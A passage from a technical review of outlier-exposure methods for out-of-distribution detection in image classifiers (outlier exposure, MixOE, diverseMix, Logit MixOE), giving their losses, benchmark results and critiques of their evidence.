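A developer who can collect real outliers can train on them instead of on blends of training images, as outlier exposure does. Three later methods add blending to outlier exposure. MixOE blends a training image with an outlier, diverseMix blends two outliers, and Logit MixOE blends the network's logits as well as the images.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a trained classifier and fine-tune it on two kinds of image at once. Training images x keep their one-hot labels y. Outliers x′ get the uniform target u:

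L = CE(p(x), y) + β · CE(p(x′), u)

The weight β is 0.5 for images. If a network with four classes gives an outlier the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the second loss is 1.82. The loss reaches its minimum of log 4, about 1.39, when all four probabilities are 0.25, which is also the lowest possible MSP.

The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from a very large collection of small web photographs, and those for the larger datasets from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The table gives AUROCs for MSP before and after fine-tuning. The averages cover eight OOD sets for each network, including noise and artificial blobs.

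| Training set | Average | Most similar OOD set | AUROC on that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 97.8% | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% → 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 87.9% | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% → 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% → 92.2% | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8% → 97.9% |
| Places365 | 66.5% → 90.6% | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% → 63.1% |

The average gains are far larger than any from Mixup or its repairs, but two of the four networks improved very little on the unfamiliar images that most resembled their training data.

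For these networks, Hendrycks and colleagues found a better score than MSP by measuring how far the whole set of probabilities is from uniform, which matches the training target more closely. The change raised the average AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 90.6% to 92.5% on Places365, but by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

Real outliers also did much better than artificial ones. On CIFAR-10, training against images from a generative network raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then raised it to 97.2%. Using training images with added noise as outliers did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues used equal blends of training images only as validation data for choosing β.

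### MixOE's blends and labels

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) investigated why outlier exposure fails on similar classes by projecting a network's features onto a plane. The training outliers surrounded the images of entirely different subjects, but they rarely reached the region much closer to the known classes. That region held the images of unfamiliar species of the same kind of animal, many of which fell inside the known classes' clusters.

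MixOE therefore creates images between the known classes and the outliers:

x = λx_in + (1 − λ)x_out

y = λy_in + (1 − λ)u

With four classes and λ = 0.7, the true class gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775, and each of the others gets 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. As λ decreases from 1 to 0, the true class's target probability falls linearly from 1, the ordinary one-hot label, to 1/K, the uniform target used in outlier exposure.

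The full loss is the ordinary loss on clean training images plus 5 times the loss on blends. Zhang and colleagues tested one version that blends pixels as Mixup does and another that pastes patches as CutMix does. Both versions start from a trained network and fine-tune it for ten epochs.

### Four tests with closely related classes

They built their tests from four datasets: 100 aircraft models, 196 car models, 200 butterfly species and 255 kinds of North American bird. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-50 on most of the classes and held out the rest as near outliers: 10 aircraft, 46 cars, 50 butterflies and 55 birds. (One table gives 12 aircraft, but the paper's class lists contain 10.) They used images from the other three datasets as far outliers. They repeated this with three random choices of held-out classes per dataset.

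The training outliers were web photographs from the WebVision collection. Zhang and colleagues first removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, to keep information about the test classes out of the outliers.

Their main measure is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images. This is 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better. The figures below are averages over the three splits, with MSP as the detection score.

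| Dataset | Outliers | Plain | Outlier exposure | MixOE, Mixup blends | MixOE, CutMix blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Near | 21.4% | 20.1% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| Cars | Near | 56.1% | 52.5% | 63.0% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | Near | 32.8% | 31.0% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Birds | Near | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Aircraft | Far | 71.2% | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Cars | Far | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
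| Butterflies | Far | 88.5% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| Birds | Far | 68.7% | 98.0% | 86.3% | 91.9% |

Outlier exposure made near outliers slightly harder to detect on all four datasets, while MixOE improved their detection by 4 to 13 points. Both methods beat plain training by a wide margin on far outliers, though outlier exposure was clearly better than MixOE for birds.

Detection of near outliers is still poor. A bird classifier trained with MixOE fails to reject almost three quarters of birds from species that were not in its training data. The gains in AUROC are also smaller, between 0.9 and 3.3 points on near outliers. MixOE does not always help, either. On one of the three aircraft splits, its Mixup version rejected 16.5% of near outliers, compared with 18.5% after plain training.

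MixOE raised classification accuracy by about one point on average, whereas outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lightly blended images act as extra training data, which matters when a class has only tens of photographs.

### Leaving out the outliers, or leaving them unblended

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) tests whether the real outliers matter by replacing each one with a second training image and splitting the label between the two images' classes, as in Mixup. The table shows the change in the percentage of OOD images rejected, in percentage points relative to plain training.

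| Dataset | Outliers | Mixup, ID images only | MixOE, Mixup blends | CutMix, ID images only | MixOE, CutMix blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Near | +3.5 | +6.1 | +3.5 | +8.0 |
| Cars | Near | +3.0 | +6.9 | +9.1 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | Near | +1.9 | +5.7 | +2.4 | +7.4 |
| Birds | Near | +2.5 | +4.3 | +2.3 | +4.3 |
| Aircraft | Far | +8.1 | +20.0 | −4.1 | +28.0 |
| Cars | Far | −2.0 | +12.2 | −12.2 | +12.5 |
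| Butterflies | Far | −0.4 | +6.4 | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| Birds | Far | +2.3 | +17.6 | −4.4 | +23.2 |

Blending only in-distribution images gave about half of MixOE's gain in detecting near outliers. On far outliers, it helped in only two of eight cases, and blending with CutMix always made detection worse.

The networks here were fine-tuned with what amounts to RegMixup's loss, so the modest gains agree with the evidence on RegMixup. They provide little evidence about ordinary Mixup and don't contradict its worse detection on CIFAR-10.

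Zhang and colleagues attribute Mixup's weak results on far outliers to the minimum confidence set by its labels. In their projection, some blends of two training images lie far from every known class, yet Mixup still trains the model to be at least 50% confident on them. MixOE trains it toward much lower confidence in the same region.

Blending ID images and adding ordinary outlier exposure with unblended outliers lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Compared with plain training and MSP, the share of outliers rejected was up to 10% lower for far outliers and up to 20% lower for near ones.

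Their explanation is a form of manifold intrusion. A blend of two training images can land in the same part of the feature space as a real outlier, where the two losses have different targets. With four classes, an even blend of two has the label 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, while an outlier at the same point has a target of 0.25 for every class. If the two kinds of image are equally common there, the prediction that minimizes cross-entropy is 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, which matches neither target.

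The explanation is plausible but rests on a two-dimensional picture. Groups of points that overlap in a plane can be far apart in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's features, and if the network can separate them, there is no conflict. It's also not obvious that a compromise on blends and outliers would reduce accuracy on clean images by 10%. The paper reports the worst cases, not the averages, so the typical damage may be smaller.

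### MixOE outside the fine-grained tests

MixOE's advantage over outlier exposure has not carried over to ordinary benchmarks. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained both methods on the CIFAR sets with the same outliers. (Jingyang Zhang is the first author of both papers, so the benchmark is unlikely to have treated MixOE carelessly.)

| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
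|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.3% |
| MixOE | 88.7% | 91.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 76.8% |

The first three columns are AUROCs. Compared with plain training, MixOE raised AUROC by about one point and outlier exposure raised it by five to eight points. MixOE also lowered accuracy here.

Yao, Han and colleagues found the same ranking with a different network and different outliers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024). MixOE's AUROC was 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.3% and 94.9% for outlier exposure. On ImageNet200, MixOE was 3.4 points behind outlier exposure on near outliers and level with it on far ones.

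One likely reason is that MixOE hardly ever trains on an unblended outlier. In the fine-grained tests with Mixup blends, α was 1, so on average half of each blend came from an image of a known class. This helps when the unfamiliar images are similar to the known ones. When they look more like the training outliers, training on unblended outliers should work better.

The fine-grained experiments scored MixOE only with MSP. They tested energy and ODIN on plain networks, where energy rejected fewer near outliers than MSP on all four datasets. None of these comparisons scored a MixOE network with KNN, so it is unknown whether MixOE improves the network's features or only its confidence.

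### diverseMix and its theorem

Yao and colleagues' method, diverseMix, blends outliers only with other outliers and leaves the training images unblended. All outliers share the same training target, so there are no labels to blend. The only purpose is to give the network a wider variety of outliers.

Yao and colleagues support this with a bound on the error of a detector h that labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

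error(h) ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/2M) + constant

where M is the number of training examples. The reducible error measures how far h is from a detector that is ideal on the training data, and good training should bring it close to zero. The complexity term depends on the kind of network.

The choice of training outliers affects the shift error. Many detectors can be ideal on the training data and still disagree about other inputs. The shift error is the largest disagreement between any such detector and one that is ideal on the test data. If all the training outliers are cars, a detector that wrongly accepts trees does as well in training as one that rejects them. Adding trees to the outliers rules out the detector that accepts them, so the shift error can only stay the same or shrink. This is the diversity theorem, and another theorem applies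 it to blended images.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every training outlier, including every blend, is truly unfamiliar. A blend of two outliers that happened to look like a known class would break this.
- Moderately even blends of outliers from two classes belong to neither class.
- The network can represent a detector that is ideal on the training outliers and on all other unfamiliar inputs at once.
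- Training makes the first two terms of the bound small, whichever outliers it uses.

Even then, the theorem shows only that the upper bound does not rise, not that the actual error falls. The only fact about blending that its proof uses is that the new set of outliers contains the old one. The same argument would cover adding noisy copies of the outliers, yet in the paper's experiments, adding Gaussian noise to half of the outliers made detection worse. The evidence that blending helps therefore has to come from the experiments.

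### How well diverseMix works

diverseMix chooses the mixing weights to suit the network's current mistakes. For two outliers with detection scores S₁ and S₂, it draws λ, the weight of the first image, from Beta(s₁α, s₂α), where

s₁ = exp(S₁/T) / (exp(S₁/T) + exp(S₂/T))

and s₂ = 1 − s₁. The average of λ is s₁. With the paper's CIFAR setting of T = 10, scores of 12 and 2 give the first outlier an average weight of 0.73. The blend thus leans towards the outlier that the network still finds more familiar.

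On the CIFAR sets, Yao and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Their loss pushes energy scores above one threshold on training images and below another on outliers, which were small crops of ImageNet pictures. They then used the energy score to detect OOD images. The figures are averages over six OOD sets.

| Outliers in training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
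|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unblended | 98.8% | 5.4% | 96.9% | 16.3% |
| With Gaussian noise on half | 98.6% | 6.7% | 95.7% | 19.9% |
| Blended, ordinary Mixup weights | 99.0% | 4.0% | 97.4% | 12.6% |
| diverseMix | 99.4% | 1.9% | 98.2% | 8.5% |

Ordinary blending of outliers improves detection, and the adaptive weights add a further improvement of about the same size. The improvement shows mainly in FPR95 because AUROC was already close to its maximum.

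It is less clear whether new kinds of object are what matters. Yao and colleagues also tried randomly changing the outliers' colours, which leaves the objects intact. They report an FPR95 of 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and 24.4% on CIFAR-100 in the main text, but 4.3% and 14.5% in the appendix. If the appendix is right, recolouring an outlier works nearly as well as blending it with another outlier using ordinary weights.

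The CIFAR tests were also fairly easy. None of the six test sets were near-OOD sets, and diverseMix had an AUROC of 100.0% for the CIFAR-10 network on two of them, the resized scene photographs from LSUN and iSUN. The OpenOOD team leaves resized LSUN out of its benchmark because visible artefacts make the images easy to detect.

ImageNet200 is a harder test, and the gain there is small. With the outlier exposure loss and MSP as the score, diverseMix reached 86.4% on near outliers and 91.4% on far ones, compared with 86.9% and 90.5% for outlier exposure without blending. Averaged over all five OOD sets, diverseMix led by 0.3 points.

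diverseMix has the broadest evidence of the three blending methods when it comes to scores. It also improved results on CIFAR-100 when the network had an extra class for outliers and used that output as the score. In a test on text, blending the numerical representations of outlier sentences raised AUROC from 91.6% to 94.0%. But each network had only the score that matched its training loss, so these experiments leave open whether a network trained for energy would also do better with KNN.

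### Logit MixOE

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep MixOE's labels but blend the logits instead of the pixels. The network processes a training image and an outlier separately, and the method averages the results:

f_mix = λf(x_in) + (1 − λ)f(x_out)

The loss compares the softmax of f_mix with MixOE's label. A second, optional term penalises the distance between f_mix and the logits of the pixel blend x:

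L_cons = ‖f_mix − f(x)‖

This consistency term trains the network to output blended logits for a blended picture. Shinohara and colleagues also added it to ordinary MixOE, so the two ideas can be assessed separately. The table gives AUROC, then accuracy, at α = 1.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 99.3%, 84.9% | 99.5%, 88.7% | 99.5%, 88.5% |
| MixOE with consistency | 99.8%, 79.6% | 99.9%, 89.2% | 99.4%, 87.6% |
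| Logit MixOE | 97.6%, 82.8% | 98.5%, 85.8% | 99.2%, 89.1% |
| Logit MixOE with consistency | 99.8%, 81.5% | 100.0%, 89.2% | 99.5%, 87.6% |

Blending logits alone was worse at detecting outliers than MixOE on all three datasets. The gains came from the consistency term, which helped MixOE almost as much when added to it. The full method beat MixOE by about half a point on birds and aircraft and matched it on butterflies, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 3.4 points.

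When the method blends logits, the mixed labels may conflict with the ordinary loss on clean images. With four classes, λ = 0.7 and an outlier whose logits are all equal, the mixed label assigns a probability of 0.775 to the true class and 0.075 to each of the others. To match it, the true class's blended logit must exceed the others by 2.34. The gap on the clean image must then be 2.34/0.7, or 3.34, which corresponds to a confidence of only 0.90, while the ordinary loss pushes that confidence towards 1.

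The AUROCs of 99% are suspiciously high. In the original MixOE experiments on the same three datasets, AUROC was about 80% to 84% on held-out classes and near 99% only on far outliers.

A possible explanation is that the accuracies were measured on validation sets rather than test sets. The aircraft accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 576. MixOE's aircraft test sets have about 3,000 images, but one of its validation sets has 604, enough for 18 full batches of 32, or 576 images. The accuracies for birds and butterflies fit the validation sets in the same way.

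Shinohara and colleagues therefore probably reported results on validation data. In MixOE's set-up, the OOD validation images come from the same web collection as the training outliers. If the new experiments also used those validation images, the 99% measures how well the model detects further web photographs, not unknown bird species. Shinohara and colleagues also don't name their detection score, so their gains are weak evidence about fine-grained detection with any particular score.

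### The need for outlier data

All these methods require a collection of outliers, which someone has to scrape, curate or download, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. The number of outliers is not the main difficulty, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 worked almost as well as their full collection.

The variety of outliers matters more than the number of images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from CIFAR-100, the average area under the precision–recall curve rose from 78.5% with ten outlier classes to 85.1% with thirty, then levelled off. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that removing images while keeping all 1,000 outlier classes did little harm to the performance of methods trained with outliers, but removing classes while keeping the number of images fixed did much more.

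A more serious objection is that results may be good because the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Outlier exposure sometimes clearly works without this resemblance. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers rejected emojis almost perfectly, although its AUROC on them was already 96.4% before outlier exposure.

In other cases, the resemblance between training and test outliers probably accounts for much of the gain. OpenOOD's training outliers for the CIFAR networks come from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of its two near test sets, Tiny ImageNet, consists of 200 other ImageNet classes. The other near set for the CIFAR-100 network is CIFAR-10, on which outlier exposure improved detection by only 0.3 points in the original experiments. If the gain on CIFAR-10 was equally small in the benchmark, the gain on Tiny ImageNet must have been about 16 points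 for the two to average eight.

On ImageNet200, with the other 800 ImageNet classes as training outliers, outlier exposure raised OpenOOD's near AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% but lowered the far AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%. In Yao and colleagues' runs on the same test sets, outlier exposure raised both.

Zhang and colleagues require the training and test outliers in OpenOOD v1.5 to come from different classes, because detection otherwise becomes ordinary supervised classification. The first version of the benchmark broke this rule. They provide no training outliers for the full ImageNet, since images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find. A developer with a broad classifier faces a similar problem, because most easily collected photographs already show one of its classes.
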